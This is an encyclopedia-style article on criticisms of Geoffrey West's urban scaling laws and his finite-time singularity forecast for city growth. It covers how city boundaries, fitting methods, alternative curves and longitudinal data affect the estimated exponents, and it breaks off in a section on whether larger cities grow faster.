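# Criticisms of Geoffrey West's urban scaling laws and finite-time singularity predictions

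## West's argument from city size to accelerating growth

Urban scaling laws are formulas that relate a city's population to what the city produces, consumes and builds. Their best-known advocate is Geoffrey West, a theoretical physicist and former president of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico. West argues that larger cities produce more per person, that this advantage makes them grow faster than exponentially, and that such growth ends in collapse unless major innovations arrive at ever shorter intervals. Critics dispute the measurements behind the first claim and the reasoning from it to the other two.

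West's argument came from biology. A mammal's energy needs rise roughly as its mass to the power 3/4, so an elephant burns less energy per kilogram than a mouse. West and his co-workers had used this regularity to explain why animals grow quickly when young and then stop. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), by Luís Bettencourt, José Lobo, Dirk Helbing, Christian Kühnert and West, applied the same reasoning to cities.

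### The scaling law

The urban scaling law holds that a city-wide quantity Y depends on population N as

Y = Y₀N^β

Y can be total wages, patents, crimes or kilometres of cable. Y₀ is a constant that sets the general level for a country's cities, and β is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line, log Y = log Y₀ + β log N, with slope β. West and his colleagues estimated β by least squares, comparing many cities within a country at about the same time. For the United States they used metropolitan areas, which combine an urban core with the surrounding places from which many people commute to it, and they looked for similar units in Europe and China.

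They sorted the results into three classes. Quantities that depend on social interaction, such as wages and inventions, are superlinear (β above 1), with exponents mostly between 1.1 and 1.3. Individual needs such as housing are linear (β about 1). Infrastructure is sublinear (β about 0.8). The table below lists some of the paper's exponents; the last column is calculated from them as 2^(β−1) − 1.

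| Quantity | Cities | β (95% interval) | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 331, US, 2001 | 1.27 (1.25–1.29) | +21% |
| Serious crimes | 287, US, 2003 | 1.16 (1.11–1.18) | +12% |
| Economic output (GDP) | 295, China, 2002 | 1.15 (1.06–1.23) | +11% |
| Total wages | 361, US, 2002 | 1.12 (1.09–1.13) | +9% |
| Total housing | 316, US, 1990 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) | none |
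| Road surface | 29, Germany, 2002 | 0.83 (0.74–0.92) | −11% |
| Gasoline stations | 318, US, 2001 | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | −15% |

If β = 1.15 and a city of one million produces $50,000 per person, a city of two million should produce 2^1.15 ≈ 2.22 times as much in total, or 1.11 times as much per person (about $55,500). A city of ten million should produce about $70,600 per person. West (2011), in *Why Cities Keep Growing, Corporations and People Always Die*, loosely translates an exponent of 1.15 into a gain of "roughly 15 percent" per doubling. The per-person gain is 11%, and a 15% gain would need an exponent of about 1.20. The difference is small for one doubling, but the growth argument below is very sensitive to β.

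Bettencourt and colleagues explain an exponent β above 1 by proposing that people in large cities have more productive contacts. If everyone in a city of N people dealt with everyone else, the number of contacts would be N(N−1)/2, so β could be at most 2. People have limited time and attention, so the real number is far lower. In their supporting information, Bettencourt and colleagues suppose that a resident of the largest city has 10 to 100 times as many productive contacts as a resident of the smallest town, and that the populations differ by a factor of ten million. The exponent is then between 1 + 1/7 and 1 + 2/7, or about 1.14 to 1.28. They present this as a rough estimate of a plausible range. Because they assumed the factor of 10 to 100, the agreement with the data is weak support for the mechanism.

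The authors also predict that if output per person rises as N^(β−1), the rates of social processes should rise in the same way. They found that walking speed in cities around the world increases with population to the power 0.09 (plus or minus 0.02), so pedestrians walk about 6% faster with each doubling of population. The reliability of all these exponents is disputed, because they change with the definition of a city and the method of fitting.

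### From output to growth

The second half of the 2007 paper turns a law about output into a law about population. It starts from a budget. A city spends its resources Y on maintaining the people it has and on adding new ones:

Y = RN + E(dN/dt)

R is the quantity of resources needed to maintain one person for one unit of time. E is the quantity needed to add one person to the population, and dN/dt is the rate at which the population grows. Substituting Y₀N^β for Y and rearranging yields the growth equation:

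dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

The substitution takes an exponent that the authors estimated by comparing different cities and applies it to a single city as it grows. Much of the later criticism concerns this step.

Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate per person, (Y₀N^(β−1) − R)/E. This is the amount each resident produces beyond what is needed to support them, divided by the amount needed to add a new resident. As the city grows, the rate falls, stays level or rises with N^(β−1).

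- **β below 1.** Output per person falls as the city grows, until it only just covers maintenance. Growth stops at a population of (Y₀/R)^(1/(1−β)). This is the S-shaped curve of a growing animal.
- **β equal to 1.** The growth rate is constant at (Y₀ − R)/E, and the population grows exponentially.
- **β above 1.** The growth rate itself rises with population. Growth is faster than exponential, and the solution becomes infinite at a definite date. This is the finite-time singularity.

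The population in West's model can become infinite at a finite date because each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose β = 1.15 and the city is large enough for maintenance to be a negligible part of its budget. Each doubling then takes about 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 10 years, the next takes 9.0, the next 8.1, and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings take a total of about 101 years. Under exponential growth, every doubling would take 10 years, so the population would never become infinite.

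For the exact date, write u = N^(1−β). The growth equation becomes linear in u, and when β exceeds 1 an infinite population corresponds to u = 0. Solving for the moment when u reaches zero gives the critical time, counted from a starting population N₀:

t_c = −[E / ((β−1)R)] × ln[1 − (R/Y₀)N₀^(1−β)]

The logarithm exists only if the expression in square brackets is positive, and this condition has a plain economic meaning. A city grows only if its output per person exceeds maintenance per person, that is, if Y₀N^(β−1) > R. Solving for N gives the minimum population for growth:

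N > (R/Y₀)^(1/(β−1))

Below this threshold the residents produce less than they cost, the population shrinks, output per person falls further, and the city collapses. At the threshold itself the city could in principle stand still, but any small disturbance would tip it into runaway growth or decline. A superlinear city in this model therefore has no stable size. (The journal version prints the inequality the wrong way round in two of three places; the supporting information has it right.)

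The supporting information gives a more general equation, in which total maintenance costs can rise faster or slower than population. Bettencourt and colleagues show that the singularity occurs only if output rises faster with population than maintenance does. If maintenance rises faster, the city settles at a stable size even when β is above 1. This matters because the main equation assumes that maintenance costs per person are the same in cities of every size, while the same paper reports that housing costs rise superlinearly, roughly in step with incomes. The published exponents do not include one for total maintenance.

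### The estimate of 50 years

To estimate the critical time, the authors interpret E/R, which has units of time, as the time an average person needs to reach productive maturity, about 20 years. For a city of one million, this gives a critical time of roughly 50 years, which shortens slowly as the population increases.

The estimate is fragile. It uses a shortened formula,

t_c ≈ [E / ((β−1)R)] × N₀^(1−β)

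which is correct only if Y₀ equals R. Setting them equal implies that the minimum population for growth is a single person. If the threshold were 100,000 people instead, the full formula with β = 1.10 would put the critical time for a city of one million at more than 300 years. The choice of exponent matters as much. A result of 50 years corresponds to β of about 1.10; the shortened formula yields 17 years at β = 1.15 and only 6 at β = 1.20. All three values lie within the range that the paper reports for social and economic quantities. The calculation shows that a critical time of decades is possible, and it cannot date a crisis for any particular city.

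### Innovation resets

Bettencourt and colleagues write that resources are limited "so the singularity is never reached". They expect that, under unchanged conditions, growth will run into those limits and the city will drop below the threshold for growth, then stagnate and collapse. The equation does not produce this drop with fixed parameters, since a city that starts above the threshold stays above it. Scarcity has to change the parameters, for instance by lowering Y₀. At β = 1.15, a fall of only 10% in Y₀ doubles the minimum population needed for growth.

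A city can postpone the singularity through an innovation reset. A major innovation changes Y₀, R or E and starts a new cycle of growth from the city's current population. The new cycle has its own critical time, so the reset does not remove the singularity. Because the critical time is proportional to N₀^(1−β) and each cycle starts from a larger population than the last, each critical time is shorter and the next innovation has to arrive sooner. "Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities" cites New York's population history, waves of technological change and world population growth as consistent with this pattern.

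At β = 1.10, a cycle that starts at one million people can last at most 50 years, and one that starts at ten million at most 40. Halving the interval would take a population 1,024 times as large. At β = 1.15 the intervals shrink faster, but halving them still takes about a hundredfold increase. The paper describes the shortening as a necessary consequence of population growth, but it is one only if the innovation that starts each cycle leaves E/R and β roughly unchanged. If longer education raised the time to productive maturity from 20 years to 25, for example, that alone would cancel the effect of tenfold growth at β = 1.10.

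The forecast is therefore conditional. Cities that keep growing superlinearly must innovate at an accelerating rate, or they will stagnate and collapse. West and his coauthors do not set a date for either outcome or define how large a change must be to count as a major innovation. They agree that nothing real becomes infinite, so an effective criticism has to show that the exponents are wrong, that they do not apply to the growth of a single city, or that growth can slow down without a collapse.

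### The argument in *Scale*

West presented the argument to a general audience in his 2017 book *Scale*, and stated it more broadly there and in related talks than in the 2007 paper. The paper described a singularity in a city's population. In a 2018 interview about the book with Radio Cafe, West applied the argument to anything one might measure about a city, from patents to murders, and to whole economies. According to *An intriguing take on complexity*, a review of *Scale* in Physics Today, the book also draws on a 2001 paper by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette on finite-time singularities in world population and in economic and financial indices.

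In 2007, West and his coauthors thought that their conclusions about cities very likely applied to corporations too. By 2011, West was reporting that companies' profits rise sublinearly with size and that companies grow fast and then level off, much as animals do. He based this on preliminary, unpublished data on American companies. He kept the same growth equation, but with an exponent below 1 it predicts that growth levels off instead of accelerating.

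The core of the argument stayed the same. West told Radio Cafe that the system collapses "well before" it reaches the singularity, and that an innovation on the scale of coal or computers resets the clock but only postpones the problem. He compared this to running on an accelerating treadmill and having to jump, more and more often, to an even faster one. In a 2020 podcast, the Santa Fe Institute's *Geoffrey West on Scaling, Open-Ended Growth, and Accelerating Crisis/Innovation Cycles*, he recalled comparing modern societies in the book to Sisyphus, who was condemned to roll a boulder up a hill for ever, except that their boulder is bigger and their hill higher each time.

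West argues that the trend cannot last by extending it to an absurd end point. In his 2011 talk, he said that societies would eventually need an innovation as large as information technology every six months. He gave no date for this, and the 2007 formula does not put it in the near future. With the parameters behind the 50-year estimate, even a city of ten million has decades between resets.

West told Radio Cafe that the forecast was "somewhat speculative", though compelling and in agreement with the data. In the Santa Fe Institute podcast, he said he was extrapolating on the assumption that the forces that dominated the past, such as the structure of social networks, would continue to dominate. He also said that the innovation that breaks the cycle might be a cultural change in how much growth people want, and that nobody knows whether a society can stay inventive and prosperous without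 growing.

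## How city boundaries and statistical methods change the exponents

To estimate a scaling exponent, a researcher must decide where each city ends and how to fit a line through widely scattered data. Either choice can change β by more than 0.15, which is the difference between linear scaling (β = 1) and the value West usually quotes (β = 1.15). This difference matters because the growth equation has no finite-time singularity at β = 1.

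### Redrawing the cities of England and Wales

The American exponents in the 2007 paper were calculated using the official boundaries of metropolitan areas. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) tried thousands of alternative city boundaries for England and Wales. They built the cities in two steps from 8,850 wards, which are small electoral districts of similar population.

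They first joined neighbouring wards whose population density exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 1 to 40 people per hectare. A threshold of 14 matched the built-up area on satellite maps well and kept Liverpool and Manchester separate. They then added each outlying ward to the cluster that received the largest share of its commuters, if that share exceeded a second threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. They also varied the minimum population of a cluster. The combinations produced more than 20,000 systems of cities.

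The table gives results for the 14-person threshold, first without commuter wards and then with every ward that sends at least 30% of its commuters to the cluster. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Quantity | Expected | β, dense clusters | β, with 30% commuting | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | superlinear | 1.00 (0.99–1.02) | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) | 535 |
| Patents, cities above 50,000 people | superlinear | 0.98 (0.84–1.13) | 0.99 (0.86–1.12) | 100 |
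| Jobs in finance | superlinear | 1.08 (1.04–1.11) | 1.08 (1.04–1.11) | 535 |
| Road area, England only | sublinear | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) | 1.04 (1.03–1.06) | 477 |
| Dwellings | linear | 0.99 (0.98–0.99) | 0.99 (0.98–0.99) | 535 |

Income scaled close to linearly with population at every density and commuting threshold. Road area should have shown economies of scale, as it did in the 2007 figures for Germany, but it grew in proportion to population or slightly faster. Finance jobs were concentrated in larger cities, but less strongly than an exponent of 1.15 would imply.

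The exponent for patents depended on the minimum population a city needed to be included. It was superlinear with a minimum of 10,000 people, but Arcaute and colleagues could not reject linearity with a minimum of 50,000. If the scaling law holds at every scale, the exponent should not depend on this cutoff. Some places with more than 180,000 people had no patents in the records for 2000–2011, while some with fewer than 2,000 had at least one.

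Arcaute and colleagues conclude that a city's history and function matter too much for population to predict its output. Cambridge produces far more patents than expected for its size because of its university, and towns such as Slough and Newbury do well because they host corporate headquarters. London outperforms the rest of the country on most indicators. Arcaute and colleagues suggest comparing it with other global hubs, since it may follow different dynamics from the country's other cities. London is also so much larger than those cities that it can change the slope of the fitted line on its own.

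Cottineau, Hatna and colleagues (2015), in *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws*, estimated exponents for France using 4,914 definitions of a city. Even between two official definitions, the exponent for manufacturing jobs differed, at 1.175 for continuous built-up areas and 0.849 for metropolitan areas. Across all the definitions, the exponent for road length ranged from 0.66 to 1.20. For most quantities, the minimum population affected the exponent more than the spatial boundary did. But the number of dwellings always scaled near linearly (0.95 to 1.03) and the number of managers and professionals always scaled superlinearly (1.02 to 1.27), as West and his colleagues would expect.

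### The defence: a city is a labour market

Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, argue that the law applies only to cities defined as functional units, or networks of people who interact strongly. In practice this means a shared labour market, which US metropolitan areas are meant to capture. Administrative districts and dense clusters may split such a network or merge several, and either error can push the exponent β towards 1.

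Merging is the easier case to follow. Suppose that β is 1.15 and that two separate cities of one million people each produce one unit of output. Together they produce 2 units, whereas a real city of two million should produce 2^1.15, or about 2.22. Anyone who counts the pair as a single city gets a point 10% below the true line. If the pair is among the largest cities in the data, it flattens the slope. (Two merged villages would pull down the other end of the line and make it steeper, so the argument depends on the merged places being large.)

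Splitting a city separates places that should be measured together, such as a business district with many jobs and few residents and the suburbs where its workers live. This can bias the exponent β upward or downward. It lowers β when the more populous parts of a city have lower incomes than the scaling law predicts for them.

This argument has some force against the British results for dense clusters, which leave out commuters. It has less force against the results for areas that Arcaute and colleagues built from commuting flows, using a threshold close to the usual one for metropolitan areas. The income exponent there was still 1.01. Adding commuters left the number of areas at 535, so small towns near a large city still count as separate cities, which weakens this evidence. But a later reanalysis of 100 of the commuting-based areas, apparently those above 50,000 people, gave an income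 exponent of 0.97. Arcaute and colleagues also checked the European Union's official Larger Urban Zones, of which England and Wales have only 21, and did not find the expected pattern there either.

Using income as the measure may explain more of the gap. Bettencourt and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that personal income in the United States includes government transfers, which flow from richer, larger cities to poorer, smaller ones. They found exponents of 1.12 for net earnings, 0.96 for transfers and 1.06–1.07 for total personal income. The British figures are for household income, which the statistical office estimated with a survey-based model. Household income could scale linearly even if production scales mildly superlinearly.

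Bettencourt and Lobo (2016), in *Urban scaling in Europe*, tested how economic output scales with city population. They used metropolitan areas that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU had defined in the same way across countries, and included only those above 500,000 people. To pool countries with different levels of wealth, they subtracted each country's average log population and average log output from its cities' values before fitting one line to all the cities. For 102 cities in 12 countries, the exponent for GDP was 1.17, with a 95% interval of 1.11 to 1.22. This agrees with the exponent of 7/6 (about 1.17) that Bettencourt had derived from a model of social contacts and travel costs.

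The national results are less secure. France had an exponent of 1.20 (1.15–1.26) from 15 cities. The United Kingdom, also with 15, had 1.12, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.25 that just reaches linearity. London strongly influences that slope, since Bettencourt and Lobo report that the next two cities, Birmingham and Manchester, have economies too small for their populations. The dataset had no British patents, so it could not settle the dispute over innovation. Bettencourt and Lobo say that British inventors file most of their patents in the United States, and that counting these shows a strong advantage for large cities. Even in the pooled European data, the patent exponent of 1.13 had an interval of 0.91 to 1.34, which includes linear scaling.

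Europe's GDP figures are good evidence that large metropolitan areas produce more per person. They do not overturn the findings of Arcaute and colleagues, because the two studies use different boundaries, measure different quantities and cover different ranges of city sizes. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the boundaries. Bettencourt and Lobo add that no theory predicts β for cities not defined as metropolitan areas, and that such cities may show no clear scaling at all. Supporters of the theory then have to define a city before they see the exponents, because otherwise they could blame any unwelcome result on bad boundaries.

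### How the fitting method affects the answer

Even with agreed boundaries, the usual method of estimating β, least squares on logarithms, has problems. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) examined it in *Is this scaling nonlinear?* The method gives a village as much weight as a city of ten million, and small cities dominate the fit because they are far more numerous. In Brazil, the 201 largest municipalities hold half the population but make up only 3.6% of the 5,565 data points. The fitted line can describe most cities well and still miss the places where most people live. The method also has to leave out every city with a count of zero, because zero has no logarithm.

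Researchers often support a scaling exponent with a high R², the share of the variation in log output that the fitted line accounts for. A high R² shows that output and population rise together, as expected for totals, but β could still equal 1. For example, the linear income fit for England and Wales has an R² of 0.98.

The usual confidence interval for an exponent is valid only if cities are independent of one another and their log deviations from the fitted line follow a normal distribution with the same spread at every city size. If those assumptions fail, even a narrow interval that excludes 1 does not rule out a linear law, and both the linear and nonlinear versions of the model may be wrong.

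Leitão and colleagues therefore compared five models of the scatter on 15 datasets. In each model the average output follows the scaling law, but the variance around it follows a rule of its own:

variance = γ × (average)^δ

Here γ sets the overall scatter and δ sets how quickly it grows with output. Two of the models use a lognormal distribution. One fixes δ at 2, which is equivalent to ordinary least squares on logarithms, and the other leaves δ free. Two more use a Gaussian distribution, one with δ fixed at 1 and one with δ free. In the fifth, patents, dollars or other units are assigned to individual people with a probability that depends on the size of their city. This model gives each person equal weight, so large cities dominate the fit.

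For each model, they used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, to compare a version with the best-fitting β to one with β fixed at 1. They accepted a nonlinear law only if it improved the score by at least 6 points, which means the data favour it by roughly 20 to 1.

For cinema attendance in 221 European cities, the same data and scaling law gave different exponents depending on how the scatter was modelled. The least-squares model gave β = 1.46 ± 0.19, so doubling a city's population would raise visits per person by 38%. The lognormal model with δ free fitted better and gave 1.00 ± 0.30, or no change per person. The best-fitting of all five models, the Gaussian with δ free, gave 1.13 ± 0.11, but it beat its own linear version by fewer than 6 points, so Leitão and colleagues called the case inconclusive.

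Their verdicts on all 15 datasets follow, with the least-squares exponent in brackets.

| Verdict | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Linear (4) | UK income (0.97), UK train stations (1.04), UK patents (0.99), OECD patents (1.29) |
| Superlinear (4) | US GDP (1.11), OECD GDP (1.12), Brazilian GDP (1.04), EU museum visits (1.42) |
| Sublinear (3) | US roads (0.85), EU libraries (0.80), Brazilian AIDS deaths (0.74) |
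| Inconclusive (4) | EU cinema attendance (1.46), EU cinema seats (1.00), EU theatres (0.91), Brazilian deaths from external causes (1.03) |

West's case is strongest for GDP, which scaled superlinearly in the US, OECD and Brazilian data. For the United States, all five models gave exponents between 1.11 and 1.14. For Brazil, the exponents were all above 1 but varied widely. Leitão and colleagues obtained 1.04 from least squares, 1.17 from the person-based model and 2.00 from one of the Gaussian models. That range is far too wide for forecasting. Under the shortened formula behind the 50-year estimate, a city of one million would reach its singularity in about 290 years at β = 1.04 and in about 11 years at β = 1.17.

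Only five of the 75 combinations of model and dataset passed a basic test of whether the model could plausibly have produced the data: two each for UK income and UK train stations, and one for OECD GDP. Most of the verdicts in the table therefore identify only the least bad of several poor descriptions. Leitão and colleagues note that a better model of the scatter might still support a nonlinear law. *Tomography of scaling* (2019) applied different tools to the same datasets, and its results did not fully match theirs in the less clear cases.

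### Recent estimates

Published exponents fall into the expected groups. *Urban Scaling Laws* (Ribeiro and Netto, 2024) presents more than 550 exponents from 70 papers, which cluster around 1.15 for social and economic quantities, 1 for individual needs and 0.85 for infrastructure. This is the broadest evidence for the three classes, but it cannot correct for a weakness that the papers share. The field usually estimates exponents by least squares on logarithms, so any bias in that method could affect many of the results.

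*Scalable Analysis of Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) covers 21,280 cities worldwide and reports exponents that differ considerably from 0.85. The exponent for night-time light was 0.83 only after cities with a GDP per person below $3,000 were excluded. *Superlinear cities, finite limits* (2026) cites an exponent of about 1.16 for Chinese GDP, almost the same as in 2007. It also cites income exponents of 1.01 for the poorest tenth of earners and 1.27 for the richest tenth. An average exponent near 1.15 can therefore hide that people on low incomes earn hardly any more in a large city than in a small one.

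In the United States, where the boundaries are least in dispute, the exponent varies with the measure of income. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, found an exponent of 1.13 ± 0.02 for total wages across 363 metropolitan areas in 2006, and similar values in every year from 1969 to 2015. Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias (2024), in *The benefits and costs of agglomeration*, used average wages in 2020 and found the equivalent of 1.057, meaning that average wages rise 4% with each doubling of population. They found 1.073 for personal income. Part of the gap between the two wage exponents may arise because average wages do not reflect differences in the number of jobs per resident.

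Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias also stress that none of these figures isolates the effect of city size. Productive people may prefer to move to large cities. If so, the exponent would reflect where they choose to live, and a city that grew by attracting average workers would gain nothing per person.

*Detectability limits of scaling laws* (Kirkley, 2026) shows why data from a single year cannot by itself determine the exponent β. Suppose a city of one million people produces $50,000 per person and a city of two million produces $55,500. The difference could mean that β = 1.15, or that β = 1 and the larger city has a baseline Y₀ that is 11% higher, perhaps because of its industries or location. If each city can have its own baseline, one observation per city is compatible with any exponent. The standard method assumes that baselines are unrelated to city size, and one year's data cannot test that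 assumption.

Following the same cities over time can separate the two readings, because a fixed baseline drops out of the comparison. Kirkley did this for personal income in 381 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019, holding their boundaries constant and removing national trends. The cross-sectional exponent was 1.071 ± 0.018. The longitudinal exponent, estimated jointly for all the cities, was 1.013 ± 0.040, which is consistent with no gain per person. One would expect such a difference, about 0.06, if productive workers and businesses had sorted themselves into large cities.

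The interval around the longitudinal estimate still includes an exponent of 1.05, and Kirkley calculates that even the best possible method would need about two decades of data on all 381 areas to distinguish exponents that differ by 0.05. The longitudinal method also assumes that a city's income does not affect its later population growth, although people move to places where incomes are rising. Finally, the estimate uses personal income, which includes the transfers that reduce the advantage of large cities, so the same test on earnings would be fairer to West.

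## Whether the scaling curve can be extended to a singularity

Even if output rises superlinearly across existing cities, West's forecast also requires the fitted curve to keep rising far beyond the largest cities in the data, and each city to move along that curve as it grows.

### How much the date depends on β

The table shows how the critical time changes with β for a city of one million people, using the full 2007 formula with E/R at 20 years. The second column sets Y₀ equal to R, as the 50-year estimate implicitly does, and the third shows the city's initial growth rate under that choice. For the last column, Y₀ is set so that the city initially grows by 1% a year. These are new calculations from the formula, not figures from the 2007 paper.

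| β | Critical time if Y₀ = R | Growth at the start if Y₀ = R | Critical time if growth starts at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 6.5 years | 74% a year | 179 years |
| 1.15 | 18 years | 35% a year | 239 years |
| 1.10 | 58 years | 15% a year | 358 years |
| 1.05 | 278 years | 5% a year | 717 years |
| 1.00 | no singularity | none | no singularity |

With Y₀ = R, the measured exponents are far too imprecise to give a date. The 95% interval for GDP in European metropolitan areas, 1.11 to 1.22, would put the singularity anywhere from 45 years away down to 4.5. Kirkley's longitudinal exponent for American incomes, 1.013, would put it about 2,800 years away, and the interval for that exponent includes 1.00, at which there is no singularity.

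The 50-year estimate also depends on an unrealistic starting growth rate. At β = 1.10, which roughly reproduces the estimate, a city of one million would already be growing by 15% a year and would double in under five years, far faster than any large American city grows. If growth starts at 1% a year, the same exponent puts the singularity more than three centuries away. The critical time is also less sensitive to β at that starting rate, since raising β from 1.10 to 1.20 halves it instead of dividing it by nine.

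### Other curves fit the same data

All these dates depend on output following a power law at every population. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, tested that assumption on the economic output of 366 US metropolitan areas in 2006. For total output he found an exponent of 1.12 and an R² of 0.96, in line with the results of West and his colleagues. If total output follows a power law, output per person should too, but for output per person R² fell to 0.24.

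The high R² for total output is weak evidence of superlinear scaling: Shalizi calculated that it would have been 0.94 even if output per person had nothing to do with city size. The remaining relationship is real but weak, and several curves describe it about equally well:

| Curve for output per person | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.24 | 26.1% |
| Logarithmic (each doubling adds a fixed amount) | 0.23 | 26.3% |
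| Logistic (levels off in large cities) | 0.26 | 25.7% |
| Free-form smooth curve | 0.29 | 25.3% |
| Same value for every city | 0 | 30% |

Shalizi also generated artificial output figures from the logistic curve, using the real city populations, and fitted a power law to them. The median exponent was 1.12 and the median R² was 0.96, the same as in the real data. A researcher could therefore measure a convincing superlinear exponent in a country where output per person levels off.

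He proposed a different explanation for the advantage of large cities. Some services, such as specialised surgery, need a large customer base to cover their fixed costs, so they locate in a few central places. In the 133 metropolitan areas with complete data, he controlled for the shares of output from information and communication technology, finance, professional and technical services, and company management. The size effect then disappeared, with the exponent for output per person at −0.003 (standard error 0.028), compared with 0.12 in the full sample.

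Shalizi's explanation makes extrapolation harder to justify. A national economy needs only so many financial centres, so a city that doubles in size will not necessarily acquire the industries of a city already twice as large. His explanation does not prove that size is irrelevant, however. A large population may be what attracts banks and head offices, and controlling for them would then remove part of the effect he was trying to measure.

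### What each curve implies for growth

The growth equation works with any of these curves. If y(N) is output per person, population grows at the rate (y(N) − R)/E. Bettencourt and colleagues solved the power-law and logarithmic cases in 2013. The result for a curve that levels off is derived from the same equation but does not come from their paper.

- **Power law.** Doubling times eventually shrink by a constant percentage, which produces the singularity.
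- **Logarithmic curve, Y = CN ln(N/N_m).** Here C sets the slope and N_m is the population at which output reaches zero. Each doubling adds the same amount to the growth rate. Doubling times might run 10 years, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, and the total of that series has no upper limit. The logarithm of the population grows exponentially, which makes the population itself an exponential of an exponential. It becomes enormous but is never infinite at a finite date.
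- **Curve that levels off.** If output per person never exceeds some maximum y_max, the growth rate never exceeds (y_max − R)/E. Population therefore stays at or below N₀e^((y_max − R)t/E), which is ordinary exponential growth.

The data cannot easily distinguish a power law that leads to a singularity from a logarithmic curve that does not. If a power law with β = 1.12 and a logarithmic curve agree at populations of 100,000 and ten million, they differ by only 4% at one million, while output per person in real cities typically differs from either curve by about 26%. Even at a billion people, far more than any city has, the power law is only 22% higher.

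Part of West's argument still holds if the scaling curve is logarithmic. In 2013, Bettencourt and colleagues showed that growth still accelerates under such a curve, and that a city with a larger starting population reaches any given growth rate sooner. They added that logarithmic and power-law growth are very hard to tell apart except close to the singularity. The case for ever-faster innovation is weaker if output per person levels off, because growth then settles towards a constant rate.

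### The reply from scale invariance

Bettencourt and colleagues defend the power law by appealing to scale invariance. This is the principle that multiplying a city's population by some factor always has the same proportional effect on its output, whatever size it starts from:

Y(λN)/Y(N) = f(λ)

Here λ is the factor by which the population N changes. Only a power law satisfies this condition for all values of N and λ. Proponents of the scaling law argue that cities of every size perform the same basic functions, so the way they work should not change at any particular population.

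A logarithmic curve does have a special population, N_m, at which output is zero and below which it is negative. Their fits put N_m at about 200 people for American patents, 257 for Japanese income and 14,454 for Brazilian murders. For Brazil, they fitted both curves to metropolitan areas and extended them to smaller municipalities. The power law did reasonably well there, but the logarithmic curve wrongly implied that towns with fewer than 14,454 people have no murders.

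This is good evidence against the logarithmic curve in small towns, but the singularity depends on what happens in very large cities. The objection also does not apply to Shalizi's logistic curve, which stays positive at every size. Scale invariance cannot settle the matter either, because Shalizi disputes whether doubling a city's population has the same effect in small and large cities. Bettencourt and colleagues have a theoretical reason to prefer the power law, since Bettencourt's model of social contacts predicts one. That makes the power law a reasonable summary of existing cities, but does not show that the same mechanism would keep working at populations no city has reached.

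### Comparing cities is different from following one

The growth equation is based on the assumption that a city of one million will become like a city of ten million as it grows. Depersin and Barthelemy (2017) point out in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* that central Paris in 1840 and Phoenix in 1990 both had about a million people, but nobody would expect them to develop in the same way afterward.

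They tested the idea on traffic delays in 101 US cities from 1982 to 2014, measuring city size by the number of car commuters. Pooling all cities and years gave an exponent of 1.36. Individual cities rarely followed it:

- In 31 cities, delay did follow a power law over time, but the average exponent was 2.46 and only two cities were below 1.5.
- In about 40% of cities, the slope changed abruptly, from an average of 5.35 to an average of 1.32. In Akron, delay per commuter stopped rising, and in Albuquerque it fell.
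- The rest showed no common pattern.

Total wages in US metropolitan areas show a similar gap. Marquis and Barthelemy found average longitudinal exponents of about 4 to 5, compared with a cross-sectional exponent of 1.13. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) reports the same kind of difference for land use. Built-up area scales sublinearly across Chinese cities, but between 2008 and 2016 it grew proportionally faster than population in 64% of them.

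Much of the gap in wages and output has a simple cause. A country's baseline Y₀ rises over time as technology improves, and this raises output even in a city whose population stands still. Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2020), in *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities*, derived a formula for the effect. With a constant cross-sectional exponent and steady growth, it becomes:

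longitudinal exponent = cross-sectional exponent + (growth rate of Y₀ ÷ growth rate of population)

If the cross-sectional exponent is 1.15 and Y₀ rises by 2% a year, a city whose population grows by 1% a year has a longitudinal exponent of 3.15. With population growth of 0.5% a year, the longitudinal exponent is 5.15, and it increases without limit as population growth approaches zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues checked this against about 5,500 Brazilian cities from 1998 to 2014. After they removed national growth, the longitudinal exponents for GDP clustered around the cross-sectional value of 1.04, although individual cities still varied. The same correction did not work for water network length. Marquis and Barthelemy object that if the exponents agree only after a nationwide trend is subtracted, the agreement does not describe how any actual city develops.

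Bettencourt and his co-authors responded to this criticism in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time* (2020). They call the infinite longitudinal exponents spurious and consider cross-sectional scaling closer to what the theory predicts. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an exponent of 4 or 5 directly measures the effect of city size.

However, it does not justify the singularity prediction. In the example above, output grows by 3.15% a year. Of this, 2 percentage points come from the rising baseline, 1 from population growth and only 0.15 from the superlinear advantage. The term that creates the singularity accounts for about a twentieth of the city's growth in output. The growth equation holds Y₀, R and E fixed between innovation resets, so it leaves out the largest source of growth in this example. Rising Y₀ could bring the singularity closer, or have no effect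 if R and E rise in step with it, and cross-sectional exponents cannot distinguish between these cases.

Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn had already accepted part of this point in their 2013 defence. They wrote that real cities grow in a more complex way than the equation describes, because their costs are more complicated and changes in Y₀ "cannot be ignored". They kept the singularity as a mathematical result but called it unphysical.

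### Whether larger cities grow faster

If β is above 1 and cities share the same parameters, the growth equation predicts that larger cities grow at a higher percentage rate, which can be checked against population records. With β = 1.15, E/R = 20 years and a city of one million growing by 1% a year, a city of ten million should grow by 3.5% a year, and cities below about 300,000 people should be shrinking.

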